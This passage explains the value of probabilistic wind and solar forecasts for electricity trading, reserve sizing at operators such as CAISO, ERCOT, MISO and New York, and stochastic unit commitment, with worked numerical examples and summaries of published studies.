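The first and tenth teams in trading differed in revenue by less than 2%. Among teams with reasonably good forecasts, excluding LSEG as an outlier, revenue was about £180,000 higher for each 1 MWh reduction in the average penalty. Offering a perfect forecast of output would have earned £92.0 million, only £3.2 million more than the winner. Perfect knowledge of both output and prices would have earned £105.2 million, so uncertainty about prices reduced revenue far more than uncertainty about output did.

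These results say little about the value of knowing the uncertainty in output. The competition used a single imbalance price but lowered it by 7 pence for every MWh of a team's surplus and raised it by the same amount for every MWh of shortage. The offer with the highest expected revenue is then

$$q^*=\mathbb{E}[y]-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi_S-\pi_D]}{0.14}.$$

If a team expected the imbalance price to be £7 above the day-ahead price, it should have sold 50 MWh less than its expected output. The best amount to sell depended only on averages, so a team that wanted the highest expected revenue did not need the width of its output distribution. Good forecasters probably traded well because the teams with good quantiles also had good central forecasts. Some of the correlation between forecasting and trading results also comes from weak teams that did badly at both. A cable fault had restricted the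 wind farm's output since January, and many teams struggled to allow for it.

Only a few teams gained much by deliberately offering more or less than their median forecast. SVK, GEB and Ihubex each earned over £500,000 more than they would have by always offering the median, which Browell and colleagues equate to a forecast improvement of more than 10%. No other team gained more than about £150,000. *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025) describes how GEB, a student team, forecast a distribution for the difference between the two prices and combined it with its output forecast. Ihubex forecast the prices and applied rules of thumb to limit its risk, while SVK trained a model on past data to predict the best offer directly.

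Even SVK was on the profitable side of the price difference in only 51.5% of half-hours. Its profit came from this small majority and from adjusting the size of its deviations, but it also had larger losses. In the worst 5% of half-hours, it lost at least £591, compared with at least £43 for Rnt.

Rnt came second by mostly offering its median forecast. Unlike the other leading teams, it based its forecasts on its own AI weather models. British imbalance prices depend partly on the forecast errors of all the country's wind farms, and Browell and colleagues suggest that Rnt benefited because its errors were less like everyone else's. An AI forecast may therefore become less valuable to each producer as more producers use it.

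Output depends on prices as well as weather. On 23 March the wind farm shut down for seven hours because prices were negative, and no team predicted it. Such shutdowns affected 37 hours of the competition. A forecast distribution that accounts only for weather uncertainty will be miscalibrated in those hours, however good the ensemble is.

### Do biased offers harm the grid?

Under either set of rules, the most profitable offer often differs from the amount the producer expects to deliver. The solar plant that sells 35 MWh expects to deliver 47. If every solar producer undersold like this, the day-ahead market would schedule too much power from other plants. This matters most in Europe, where plant owners do their own scheduling. The bias should partly correct itself, because frequent surpluses would lower the price of surplus power and make shortages rarer, which would raise the best quantile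 to offer. North American ISOs can also check offers against their own net load forecasts.

A single imbalance price has the advantage of rewarding deviations that help the grid. IEA Wind Task 36's *Value of Forecast for a wind power plant Owner* (2022) points out that a wind plant can earn more by deviating than by selling exactly what it will produce, if its imbalance offsets the grid's. When a producer correctly expects a shortage and offers less than it expects to produce in the day-ahead market, other plants schedule more, and the producer's surplus then arrives when the grid needs it.

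Large deviations based on poor price forecasts are risky. Producers that rely on similar forecasts may all sell less in advance than they expect to produce for the same evening, and the resulting surplus can make that decision unprofitable. Browell also notes that the single price gives producers only a weak incentive to forecast their output accurately. The Belgian results suggest that the price discourages the largest deviations because they lose the wind farm money, but a producer learns this only after its imbalance has affected the grid. None of these studies measured what biased offers cost the whole system. Small deviations by producers with good price forecasts are probably harmless or slightly helpful, but all-or-nothing offers from a large wind farm can leave the grid operator with a bigger imbalance than the weather alone would have caused.

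## How do grid operators set reserves from forecast uncertainty?

The grid operator has to cover the gap between forecast and actual net load, whatever producers have sold in advance. It can use the cost-loss rule to decide how much reserve to hold. If holding one more megawatt ready for an hour costs $5, and being one megawatt short for an hour costs $200, the operator should add reserve until the chance of a shortage falls to 5/200, or 2.5%. That means holding enough to cover the 97.5th percentile of its net load errors.

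When one kind of reserve runs short, the operator often only has to start an expensive plant at short notice. If every shortage meant cutting off customers, the right percentile would be much higher. In their Texas simulations, Jascourt and colleagues valued each lost MWh at $9,000, which would then justify adding reserve until the risk of a shortage fell to about 0.06%. Many operators simply aim to cover 95% of errors, leaving out 2.5% at each end, though deciding which errors to count is harder than choosing the percentage.

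### From fixed amounts to the day's own spread

The simplest reserve requirement is a fixed amount. New York bases its requirement mainly on the largest single failure the grid could suffer, the loss of a nuclear plant. The state holds 1,310 MW of reserves that can respond within 10 minutes, and 2,620 MW in total that can respond within 30 minutes (Bin Walid, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Economic and Reliability Value of Improved Offshore Wind Forecasting*). These reserves protect the grid against a plant failure, but the amounts do not change with the weather.

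An operator can instead use the forecast errors of recent days. Until February 2023, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) collected the errors for the same hour on the previous 40 weekdays, or the previous 20 weekend days, and used their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to set its reserve requirements. With only 40 days, the 97.5th percentile lies close to the largest error, so one bad day can raise the requirement for weeks.

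A more selective method sorts past errors by the conditions that were forecast at the time. Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues (2021), in *Operating Dynamic Reserve Dimensioning Using Probabilistic Forecasts*, divided a year of forecast errors from California into 20 groups. They grouped errors in demand and wind by the forecast level, and errors in solar output by how fast the forecast was changing. Tomorrow's reserve depends on the errors in the group that matches tomorrow's forecast. The method requires only a point forecast and an archive of past forecasts and their errors.

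Finally, the operator can use the spread of that day's forecast. It can read the percentile directly from the forecast distribution, or it can add the spread to the conditions it uses to sort past errors. The two approaches give very different results if the ensemble is overconfident.

### A clear day and a day of broken cloud

Suppose the last 40 days on a grid consisted of 24 clear days, 6 days of thin, even cloud and 10 days of broken cloud. Net load errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 400 MW under broken cloud and 100 MW on all other days. The point forecast of solar output is high on clear days and moderate on both kinds of cloudy day. The operator will accept a 2.5% chance of a shortage.

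| Errors used to set the reserve | Clear day (MW) | Thin cloud (MW) | Broken cloud (MW) | Average (MW) | Chance of a shortage under broken cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recent days | 513 | 513 | 513 | 513 | 10% |
| Days with a similar point forecast | 196 | 700 | 700 | 398 | 4% |
| Days with a similar spread | 196 | 196 | 784 | 343 | 2.5% |

If the operator pools all recent errors, it buys over 300 MW too much on a clear day and 271 MW too little under broken cloud. An operator that checked only its yearly record would miss this, because the 10% risk on cloudy days and the almost zero risk on other days still average 2.5%.

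Using the spread cuts the average reserve by a third without changing the overall risk. It also reduces the average shortage, counting days without one as zero, from 4.7 MW to 1.7 MW. But about two-thirds of the cut in reserve requires only the point forecast, which already separates clear days from cloudy ones. The rest comes from using the spread to separate thin cloud from broken cloud. How much that matters on a real grid depends on how often days with the same point forecast differ in uncertainty.

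Suppose the ensemble has only half the spread it should have. An operator that reads the 97.5th percentile directly from the forecast buys 98 MW of reserve on settled days and 392 MW under broken cloud, and runs short 16% of the time whatever the weather. This is far worse than ignoring the forecast. An operator that sorts past errors by spread avoids the problem because it sets reserves using the errors that occurred when the spread was this narrow.

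### Ramping reserve in California

The most detailed study of this approach is of the flexible ramp product, a reserve that CAISO introduced in 2016 to cover unexpected changes in net load from one 15-minute interval to the next. When the market software schedules power plants, it ensures that they can change output fast enough to meet the next interval's forecast net load plus an allowance for error. A second allowance covers net load that falls further than expected. Both allowances are based on differences between an earlier forecast for the 15-minute interval and later forecasts for the 5-minute periods within it.

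Hobbs, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Using probabilistic solar power forecasts to inform flexible ramp product procurement*, showed that CAISO's histogram of recent errors gave almost identical requirements for a cloudy day and a sunny day five days apart in August 2019. They instead based the requirements on a probabilistic solar forecast. IBM's Watt-Sun system supplied statistically corrected forecasts of sunlight two hours ahead for up to ten sites. They measured uncertainty as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of these forecasts, averaged over the sites. The upper percentiles of the net load error rose strongly with this distance.

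They also found that errors were largest when the median solar forecast was moderate, and smaller when it was very high or very low. The point forecast therefore gives some of the same information as the width, as in the hypothetical example.

One way to turn the width into a requirement is quantile regression. A month of data contains too few extreme errors to fit the 97.5th percentile reliably, so Hobbs and colleagues fitted the 50th and 90th percentiles and extrapolated, assuming a normal distribution:

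$$q_{0.975}=q_{0.5}+\frac{1.96}{1.28}\,(q_{0.9}-q_{0.5}).$$

If the fitted percentiles are 100 and 300 MW, the requirement is 406 MW. This method is more stable than fitting the extreme directly, but the requirement will be too low if large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies.

The other way is to use the errors from past intervals with similar weather. The nearest-neighbour method describes each interval by a few numbers from the solar forecasts, such as the median and the width. It then finds the past intervals with the closest numbers and builds a histogram of their errors. In a test on February 2020, CAISO's own requirement fell short nearly 8% of the time, although it was meant to cover errors up to the 97.5th percentile. About 325 MW of reserve turned out not to be needed. The nearest-neighbour method reduced this surplus to 250 MW with the same frequency of shortages.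 Alternatively, it could cut shortages to 6% with about the same surplus. The nearest-neighbour results are for the better of two versions, and an operator would have had to choose between them in advance.

A related paper, *Sizing ramping reserve using probabilistic solar forecasts* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2022), reports that the nearest-neighbour method can cut ramping requirements by up to 25% without making the system less reliable. Many of the same researchers worked on both papers, and both use Californian data, so the second does not independently confirm the first. A 25% cut in the requirement would also lower total grid costs by much less than 25%, because reserves are a small part of those costs. CAISO's operating reserves cost almost $200 million in 2020, out of about $8 billion for energy and reserves together.

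To estimate the effect on cost, Hobbs and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 118 buses (nodes). They gave it a Californian mix of power plants and about a tenth of California's demand, with solar supplying 10% of the energy. The simulation covered 9 to 30 March 2020 and followed the market from the day-ahead schedule to real time.

| Ramping requirement | Production cost ($ million) | Cost due to uncertainty ($ million) | Wind and solar output curtailed (GWh) |
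|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram of recent errors | 23.445 | 0.443 | 69.1 |
| Based on the solar forecast's uncertainty | 23.049 | 0.048 | 63.9 |
| Perfect forecast | 23.002 | 0 | 63.3 |

Production cost fell by 1.7%, which Hobbs and colleagues round to 2%. Much of the saving came from intervals with a lower requirement, when fewer conventional plants had to run and the grid could take more solar power. Some also came from buying more reserves when they were needed. On the evening of 16 March, the histogram gave a low requirement, and the four plants covering the sunset could not increase their output any further, so the real-time market had to start a large, expensive fifth plant. With the higher requirement from the solar forecast, a smaller plant was already running and the large one stayed off.

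The result is encouraging but fragile, because most of the saving came from a single week. Hobbs and colleagues calculate that a similar saving on the full Californian grid would be worth over $100 million a year, but they call this figure only suggestive because other months and larger grids may give very different results. The new requirement also removed almost 90% of the cost of uncertainty without making the forecast more accurate. This share is surprisingly high, and a longer trial might well give a lower one. No customers lost power in any of the three cases, so the test could not show a difference in reliability.

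The baseline matters even more because CAISO's histogram took no account of the weather. The comparison therefore combines the value of knowing that tomorrow will be cloudy with the value of knowing how uncertain the forecast is. Hobbs and colleagues did not simulate a requirement that used only the point forecast, so their results do not separate the two.

### What California does now

CAISO did change its method, but it chose to use point forecasts. Since February 2023 it has estimated the percentiles of net load error from the forecast levels of demand, solar and wind. Motley (2024), in *Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis*, explains that market participants had asked for a method that used weather forecasts as well as history. The first step is a set of quantile regressions for demand, solar and wind separately. The software combines the results into one number, which CAISO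 calls the mosaic variable $m$, and a final regression gives the requirement:

$$\text{requirement}=A+Bm+Cm^2.$$

According to CAISO's rules, each hour of the day has its own regression, which the operator updates daily from the previous 180 days.

Before the change, *Flexible Ramping Uncertainty Calculation in the Western Energy Imbalance Market (WEIM)* (Zhou, 2022) reported that the regression covered about as many errors as the histogram with a lower average requirement. *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty* (Jeong, 2023), written for CAISO's market monitoring department, found that the two methods performed almost identically in the first eight months of live use, with the histogram covering slightly more errors and the regression requiring slightly less reserve. It also found that the data used to select the regression were wrong because they had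 been calculated by subtracting the forecast for the wrong interval.

One explanation is that the forecast levels are weak predictors of the size of extreme errors. Only 35% of Jeong's regression coefficients were statistically different from zero. When a predictor carries no information, a regression on it gives roughly the same result as a histogram of all days.

There are also few extreme errors to learn from. For each hour, 180 days provide about 514 observations on weekdays and 205 at weekends, of which only about 13 and 5 lie beyond the 2.5th percentile. These are not independent, because each day supplies four 15-minute observations for the same hour, so one bad day could account for most of the weekend extremes. Jeong also found that summer demand forecasts were sometimes far above anything in the previous 180 days, which produced extremely large requirements.

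Jeong recommended that CAISO consider returning to the histogram while it developed something better. The review is strong evidence that conditioning on the forecast does not automatically help. It is not a test of the method Hobbs and colleagues proposed, because CAISO's regression doesn't use the width of the solar forecast. But a regression on the width would have the same shortage of extreme errors.

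CAISO kept the regression and extended it. Matsunobu's *Adapting probabilistic forecasts based on conditions* lists it as the method for both the flexible ramp product and a newer day-ahead product, the imbalance reserve. The imbalance reserve covers changes in the net load forecast between the day-ahead and 15-minute markets, again with the 97.5th percentile as the target. CAISO also tested other ways of sampling the historical data, which gave mixed results in its *Imbalance Reserves Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary* (2025). Coverage moved away from the target in several of the areas tested.

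The imbalance reserve went into service on 1 May 2026. The day before, the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring (2026) argued in *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting* for starting with the lowest possible requirements to limit the risks of a new product. Test runs had shown persistently high costs, but CAISO's *Energy market observations report* (2026) attributes these to limited data and notes that they did not appear in live operation. CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance May Report* (2026) gives an average price below 1.50 dollars per MWh for the first month, with the requirement fully met in California. Gas and solar plants supplied most of the reserve. The low price shows that the reserve was easy to buy in one spring month, but it does not show whether the required amount was right.

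### Three utilities and a stronger baseline

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organisation, compared probabilistic reserves with dynamic reserves calculated from point forecasts and their past errors. Dynamic reserves change with expected conditions, which makes them a tougher baseline, and the Californian simulation did not include them. EPRI's project worked with Duke Energy in the Carolinas, Southern Company in the south-east and Hawaiian Electric on Oahu.

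Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues developed the project's methods with Californian data and tried them on 1 July 2020, a day of mixed weather. From 4 pm to 6 pm, the solar forecast had a long tail towards low output. Setting the reserve directly from the forecast distribution gave a much larger upward requirement than setting it from past errors. From 6 am to 3 pm, it gave a smaller requirement, because the forecast spread was narrower than the errors that had occurred in similar conditions.

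They also ran 1,000 solar scenarios through the relationship between past forecasts and errors, then averaged the resulting reserves. The average was almost the same as the reserve calculated from the single forecast, because averaging cancels out the high and low scenarios. A probabilistic forecast therefore adds nothing to the calculation if a later step discards the spread.

Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues favour a hybrid that uses the larger of the historical and forecast-based requirements for each hour. They found that it had the lowest risk of a shortage at all times, which was inevitable because it never holds less reserve than either method alone. They did not count the cost of the extra reserve. The hybrid is still a sensible precaution for an operator that doesn't yet trust its forecast spread. In the hypothetical example, it would prevent an overconfident ensemble from lowering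 the reserve, but it would also give up all the savings on clear days.

In the full simulations for the three utilities, probabilistic forecasts typically saved only a small fraction of total costs, even where the savings came to millions of dollars. Tuohy, Ortega Vazquez and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Probabilistic Tools for Solar Uncertainty (OPTSUN)*, concluded that dynamic reserves based on point forecasts were "already very good". Probabilistic forecasts could still help the utilities prepare for difficult days.

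The benefit also took a different form at each utility. On Duke's system with a high share of solar, the new methods reduced violations, which are failures to meet balancing or reserve requirements, but at some extra cost. The project studied Southern Company with 7 to 20 GW of solar and found a clear trade-off between reliability and cost. In Hawaii, the probabilistic forecast raised the reserve on at least one day but total cost fell, much as on the March evening in the Californian simulation. Tuohy and colleagues warn that the choice of settings, such as which percentile to cover, will be important.

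Wang, Tuohy and colleagues (2023) reported more positive results in a later paper from the project, *Quantifying the value of probabilistic forecasting for power system operation planning*. They simulated a realistic model of the Southern Company system with medium and high levels of solar power, and found that probabilistic forecasting lowered operating costs and improved reliability, as measured by the amount of balancing and reserve violations. These results are compatible with the earlier conclusion because the savings could still be small compared with a utility's total fuel bill.

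EPRI's result therefore differs less from the Californian one than it first appears to. Even a perfect forecast would have saved only 1.9% of total cost in the Californian simulation, and EPRI's baseline already included the savings that a point forecast can provide. For an operator that still uses a fixed reserve amount or a plain histogram, the first improvement to try is a requirement that varies with expected conditions, although California's experience shows that this can fail too.

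### Smaller reserves but higher costs in Texas

ERCOT, the Texas operator, relies on non-spinning reserve for large forecast errors and plant failures. Most of it comes from plants that are switched off but can start within 30 minutes. In 2019, ERCOT set the amounts once a year. For each month and each four-hour block of the day, it took the net load forecast errors from the same month in the previous three years and used a percentile between the 70th and the 95th. It used a higher percentile for hours when net load tends to change quickly.

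As part of SUMMER-GO, the forecasting project described earlier, Jascourt and colleagues let the percentile vary with the uncertainty of the latest net load forecast. If $\sigma_t$ is the forecast standard deviation for hour $t$, the percentile is

$$P_t=70+25\cdot\frac{\sigma_t-\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}}.$$

The reserve for the least certain hour equals the 95th percentile of past forecast errors. The most certain hour uses the 70th percentile, and an hour halfway between uses the 82.5th. Reserves for 2018 were based on errors from 2017 because three years of data were not available.

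| How the reserve was set | Average reserve (MW) |
|---|---|
| ERCOT's method, in four-hour blocks | 2,354 |
| Hourly values, set once a year | 2,210 |
| Percentile updated every week | 2,026 |
| Percentile updated every day | 1,857 |
| Percentile updated every hour | 1,165 |

The large cuts don't show that the forecast made reserves more efficient, because the formula changes the level of risk as well as the estimate of uncertainty. The average reserve may be smaller only because the operator accepted a lower percentile more often. Hobbs and colleagues' comparison at an equal frequency of shortages is more informative. The hourly version also sets the requirement only an hour ahead, which is too late to start a plant that needs five hours.

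Jascourt and colleagues then simulated the Texas market on an artificial grid with realistic plants and demand. They compared the adaptive reserve with ERCOT's method and with no non-spinning reserve.

| Cost (thousand dollars) | No reserve | ERCOT's method | Adaptive reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 21,141 | 21,221 | 21,310 |
| Starting and stopping plants | 64 | 76 | 91 |
| Penalties for reserve shortages | 0 | 95 | 33 |
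| Total | 21,205 | 21,392 | 21,434 |

The adaptive reserve was smaller for most of the day, yet total cost rose by 0.2%. The requirement peaked in the early morning and late afternoon, and about 60 fast gas plants switched on and off as it changed. More capacity was also running, which raised production costs. A lower requirement can never increase the cost of a single optimised schedule, but it could here because the market makes its decisions in stages, with separate runs for the day ahead, each hour and every five minutes.

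The adaptive requirement cut the penalties for shortages of regulating reserve by about two-thirds, a benefit that the total partly hides. Regulating reserve corrects small imbalances within five minutes and has to come from plants that are already running. ERCOT's larger requirement kept many of the most flexible plants switched off, so they could not provide it. The adaptive requirement freed some of them to run. An operator that calculates each reserve separately can miss such effects.

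The case without any reserve was the cheapest, but only because nothing in the simulation required it. None of the three cases cut off any customers. A test like this can measure the cost of reserve, but it is a poor measure of its value when a large plant fails on a cloudy evening.

ERCOT has since put a probabilistic tool into service. Khan (2025), in *Probabilistic Near-term Uncertainty & Risk Assessments*, describes how it simulates many possible courses of net load over the next seven days. For wind and solar, the tool takes the central forecast $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from commercial forecasts. It then draws a past error from a pool of similar days over three years, expressed as a multiple $z$ of the standard deviation forecast at the time, and calculates

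$$\text{simulated value}=\mu+z\sigma.$$

Suppose solar output once fell two standard deviations below its forecast. If the simulation draws that past error, it gives a shortfall of 2,000 MW on a day when the standard deviation is 1,000 MW, and 800 MW on a settled day when it is 400 MW. The method also corrects for overconfident forecasts. If the commercial forecasts have had too little spread, past errors will be large multiples of that spread, and the simulated range will widen.

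The tool adds random plant failures and shows operators a range for the capacity left over in each hour. It does not set the size of the reserve. In June 2025, Khan's list of next steps still included estimating the probability of having to use reserves and studying how much risk is acceptable.

### Offshore wind in New York

New York plans to have 9 GW of offshore wind by 2035, and its grid operator is developing reserves that change with conditions. One proposal is to hold reserves equal to the difference between the median wind forecast and the output the farms should exceed 90% of the time. If the median is 454 MW and the farms have a 90% chance of producing at least 344 MW, the reserve is 110 MW.

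Bin Walid and colleagues applied this rule to the planned wind farms, using wind measured from buoys in 2019 and 2020. They compared a regional weather model with a machine-learning system that corrects it using local measurements. Their baseline was fair, unlike the Californian one, because they added the weather model's past errors to its forecast. The machine-learning system reduced the annual cost of reserve by 3.2 million dollars, or 5.5%, to 54.7 million. The saving was only 1.65 million when they ignored the links between errors in successive hours.

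The new system's average error in wind power was about 9% smaller, so part of the saving must come from a better central forecast. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing each day's uncertainty. The saving of only 5.5% is also hard to reconcile with the reduction in reserves, which was 11% to 25% depending on the season and location. It would make sense if most of the reduction came in hours when reserve was cheap. Bin Walid and colleagues calculated cost by multiplying the amount of reserve by its typical price in 2019 to 2023. They did not simulate the grid's schedule, so their results could not show the Texas problem of plants switching on and off.

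Accounting for the fact that the wind farms don't all fall short together saved a further $3.9 million, or 7.2%. As with solar farms, their combined uncertainty is smaller when the sites are less closely correlated. Off New York, summer correlations between farms ranged from 0.97 for close neighbours to 0.62 for a more distant pair. But Bin Walid and colleagues used the correlation between the farms' outputs, whereas reserve has to cover forecast errors. Two farms' outputs can rise and fall together as forecast and still have unrelated errors, so the true saving could be larger or smaller.

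Bin Walid and colleagues also simulated the risk of losing supply, using one week from each season, and found it about 19% lower in 2035 with the better forecast. The results for 2030 are less consistent. In summer, the risk was lowest, at 0.17%, with the crudest forecast, which assumes that the latest wind will continue, and 0.80% with the machine-learning system. One week per season is too little to estimate the risk precisely.

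### High-risk hours at MISO

MISO, which runs the grid in 15 central US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, uses a simpler form of weather-dependent reserve. It calculates a normal and a high level for each type of reserve and updates them every season. Machine-learning models then predict which hours of the next day will be unusually uncertain. For those hours, MISO raises the requirement to the high level before the day-ahead market closes.

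MISO's *Load Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) describes four kinds of capacity that are moving to this system, from regulating reserve, which responds within seconds, to a margin for the whole next day. Short-term reserve, which covers errors from 30 minutes to three hours ahead, is the furthest along. MISO began labelling the hour of peak demand in January 2024 and extended the labels to all hours in March 2026. In May 2026 it was still preparing to switch the ramping and regulating requirements between levels each day.

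Using all hours, rather than only peak hours, can change a day's uncertainty rating. *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026) gives the example of 16 March 2026, when the model rated uncertainty as medium at the evening peak, so the old method would have rated the day as medium. But the model rated the nine hours from 10 am to 7 pm as high, and MISO classed the whole day as high. Solar power makes such days more likely because the most uncertain hours can fall outside peak demand.

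The day-ahead model predicts a single number of megawatts for each hour's uncertainty, rather than a probabilistic forecast. That number covers plant failures and imports as well as demand, wind and solar, and MISO converts it into a low, medium or high label. MISO's researchers are studying probabilistic versions. Labels are easy for market participants to understand, and they avoid the sudden jumps that CAISO's regression produced in summer. But they discard information, since an hour just above the threshold for "high" gets the same reserve as the most uncertain hour of the year.

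The high level may also be too low when the forecast is uncertain. For ramping reserve, the normal level covers the 95th percentile of net load errors in the same season of the past two years, and the high level covers the 97th. Both percentiles are calculated from all days, not just the uncertain ones. On the hypothetical grid with broken cloud on 10 of 40 days, the 95th percentile across all days is 338 MW and the 97th is 470 MW. Raising the requirement from 338 MW to 470 MW on days with broken cloud cuts the chance of a shortage on those days from 20% to 12%. To reach 3%, the operator would need 752 MW.

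MISO also adds a separate percentile for errors from thermal plants that do not follow their instructions, which has the opposite effect. If the two kinds of error are independent and equally large, adding their 95th percentiles covers about 99% of the combined errors. The actual level of protection is therefore hard to infer from the stated percentiles. To measure it, MISO would have to check how often it runs short in hours with a high label.

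Campbell reports that the model performed well during Winter Storm Enzo in January 2025, when larger reserves helped MISO have enough plants ready. An operator's account of one storm is limited evidence, because any method that raised reserves before a widely forecast storm would have looked good. A stricter test would compare shortages and costs under the model over a full year with those under a reserve requirement that changed only by season and hour.

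## When does it pay to plan over many weather scenarios?

An operator that holds a reserve builds its schedule around one forecast and adds a margin for errors. It could instead optimise over many weather scenarios at once, which is called stochastic unit commitment when the decision is which plants to start. Planning this way can prepare for problems that a margin misses, such as a battery that runs empty too early, but it takes much more computing and changes little on many days.

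### Deciding now and correcting later

Most versions use two-stage stochastic optimisation. The first stage contains decisions that can't wait, such as starting slow thermal plants. The second contains the corrections operators can still make once they see the weather, such as turning on a fast backup plant. Let $x$ be the first-stage decision and $c(x)$ its cost. If scenario $s$ has probability $p_s$ and the cheapest correction in it costs $Q_s(x)$, the best plan is the $x$ that minimises

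$$c(x)+\sum_s p_s\,Q_s(x).$$

Suppose tomorrow's net load is equally likely to be 100 or 200 MW. Slow plants cost $30 for each MW the operator commits, whether or not the power is needed. Fast backup costs $100 per MW.

| Slow plants committed (MW) | Cost of slow plants (dollars) | Cost of backup if net load is 200 MW (dollars) | Average total cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
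| 150 | 4,500 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 200 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |

An operator that plans for the average net load commits 150 MW and pays 7,000 dollars on average. If it plans over both cases, it commits 200 MW and pays 6,000 dollars on average. The 1,000 dollars it saves by planning over both cases is called the value of the stochastic solution. With perfect foresight, the operator would commit exactly what it needed each day, at an average cost of 4,500 dollars. The value of perfect information is therefore 1,500 dollars, the most that better forecasts could still save.

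The value of the stochastic solution can't be negative if the scenarios and their probabilities are right, because planning for the average is one of the options in the optimisation. But it would be zero if backup cost 60 dollars per MW instead of 100, because every commitment from 100 to 200 MW would then cost 6,000 dollars on average. Scenario planning pays when errors in one direction cost much more than errors in the other.

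Planning over many scenarios also requires the scenarios to be calibrated. Suppose an overconfident ensemble puts net load at 140 or 160 MW. The operator then commits 160 MW and pays 6,800 dollars on average, so it saves only 200 of the possible 1,000 dollars.

In this example, the operator could do just as well by planning for 150 MW and holding 50 MW of slow plant as reserve. A fair test should therefore compare scenario planning with a schedule that has a sensible reserve. Scenario planning can outperform such a schedule only by accounting for things a single margin can't represent, especially the links between one hour and the next.

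### Why storage needs whole scenarios

Suppose a forecast gives each of two evening hours a 50% chance of a 50 MWh shortfall, and a battery has no time to recharge between them. How much charge the battery needs depends on how likely the two shortfalls are to happen together.

| Relation between the two hours | Chance of no shortfall | Chance of one | Chance of two | Charge that covers every case (MWh) |
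|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfalls always come together | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100 |
| Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100 |
| Exactly one always occurs | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50 |

The hourly probabilities are the same in all three rows and could be perfectly calibrated in each. An operator who sees only those probabilities can't tell whether 50 MWh will always be enough or will fall short half the time.

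Jascourt and colleagues tried to build a schedule from a separate distribution for each hour. The scheduling software has to track a battery's charge from hour to hour and respect limits on how fast a thermal plant can change its output. Separate hourly distributions don't describe how one hour relates to the next, so the team used complete solar scenarios in its dispatch tests instead.

The same issue arises over longer periods. Finney describes a hypothetical British gas supplier that gets enough piped gas for normal demand and needs shipments of liquefied gas for anything above that. Demand depends on the temperature and the wind, because gas plants run more when wind farms produce less. The supplier has to order a shipment before it knows how cold and calm the next ten days will be. Under ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, the ships already on their way will just cover the extra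 demand, and under the American single forecast, there will be gas to spare. But in most of ECMWF's ensemble members, the supplier needs another shipment.

Finney stresses that the supplier should keep each ensemble member's path, not just its final total. Suppose the supplier can cover 100 units of extra demand, and two members both reach 120 by day 10. If one has already reached 110 by day 5, a ship that arrives on day 7 is too late for that member, but it would solve the problem in the other if demand there stays within 100 until the ship arrives.

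The example is less convincing as an argument for using probabilities. If most members show a shortage, the ensemble's median does too, so the supplier would also have ordered gas with a better point forecast. The probabilities would matter more if only a fifth of the members showed a shortage and running out of gas cost ten times as much as an unnecessary shipment. The supplier might also be able to wait a day for a new forecast, which a simple two-stage model doesn't include as an option.

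### A cloudy day with batteries

Jascourt and colleagues compared the two kinds of schedule on a simulated grid with batteries and a high share of solar power. The solar farms could supply reserve by holding back some of their output. One schedule used a point forecast, and the other minimised the average cost over the 31 solar scenarios from which that forecast came, so both had the same central forecast. A second simulation then tested each schedule against the actual weather in five-minute steps.

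On 15 March, a cloudy day, the point forecast was 3 to 5 GW too high. The schedule based on it relied on solar power to charge the batteries. Without that power, coal and gas plants had to use their reserve to cover the shortfall. Around midday the grid had no upward reserve left and could not meet all demand.

The stochastic schedule kept more gas plants running and cost 3.8% more, but it left only 1.5% of the day's requirement for spinning reserve (reserve from capacity already running) unmet. Part of that shortage came just before noon, when solar output fell below the lowest of the 31 scenarios. Scenario planning offers little protection against weather that none of the scenarios contains, so an underdispersed ensemble is dangerous here too.

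This doesn't mean that scenario planning raises costs by 3.8%. The comparison appears to count only the cost of starting and running thermal plants, not the cost of the shortages. It also covers one day with an unusually bad forecast, whereas the value of the stochastic solution is an average over good and bad days. However, operators in the simulation couldn't start more plants during the morning or stop charging the batteries, so it probably exaggerated the trouble that the point forecast would cause. It also didn't test a point forecast with a larger reserve on cloudy days.

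Jascourt and colleagues also report that the stochastic schedule cost 13% less than running the grid without batteries or solar reserves. Most of that saving comes from the equipment. The schedule based on the point forecast used the same equipment and cost about 16% less than the grid without it, but was much less reliable.

Some problems were unrelated to forecast uncertainty. On 15 April, a clear day with an almost perfect forecast, the grid still ran short at sunrise because the day-ahead schedule used hourly averages, which jump by several gigawatts between hours, while real output rises smoothly. A finer time step would fix this, but more scenarios would not.

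The project also tried a risk-averse schedule. It could hold less spinning reserve, subject to a penalty based on conditional value at risk, which here is the average outcome in the worst 10% of cases. At first the software cut reserve at night, when there was no solar uncertainty to manage, and left the grid short. Jascourt and colleagues then limited these cuts to daylight hours. On a test day with more sun than forecast, the risk-averse schedule cost 0.3% more than the ordinary stochastic schedule and brought no clear benefit, so they recommend the ordinary one.

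That is evidence against this particular penalty, but risk aversion can still be reasonable. In the worked example, suppose the chance of a 200 MW net load is only 20%. Committing 100 MW then has the lowest average cost, 5,000 dollars, but it costs 13,000 dollars on days when the net load is 200 MW. A cautious operator could reasonably commit 200 MW and pay 6,000 dollars every day instead.

### Average savings in larger tests

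A presentation by von Bremen, Schyska and colleagues (2023), *Evaluating the value of probabilistic forecasts in power systems*, comes closer to measuring the value of the stochastic solution. They modelled a five-node network with wind farms and gas turbines. A conventional market scheduled the turbines with the best single forecast, and a stochastic market used 50 ensemble members as scenarios. The average cost was 2.72 euros per MWh in the conventional market and 2.38 in the stochastic one, a saving of 12.5%. The stochastic market cost more a day ahead because it scheduled more gas, but its schedule then needed very little correction.

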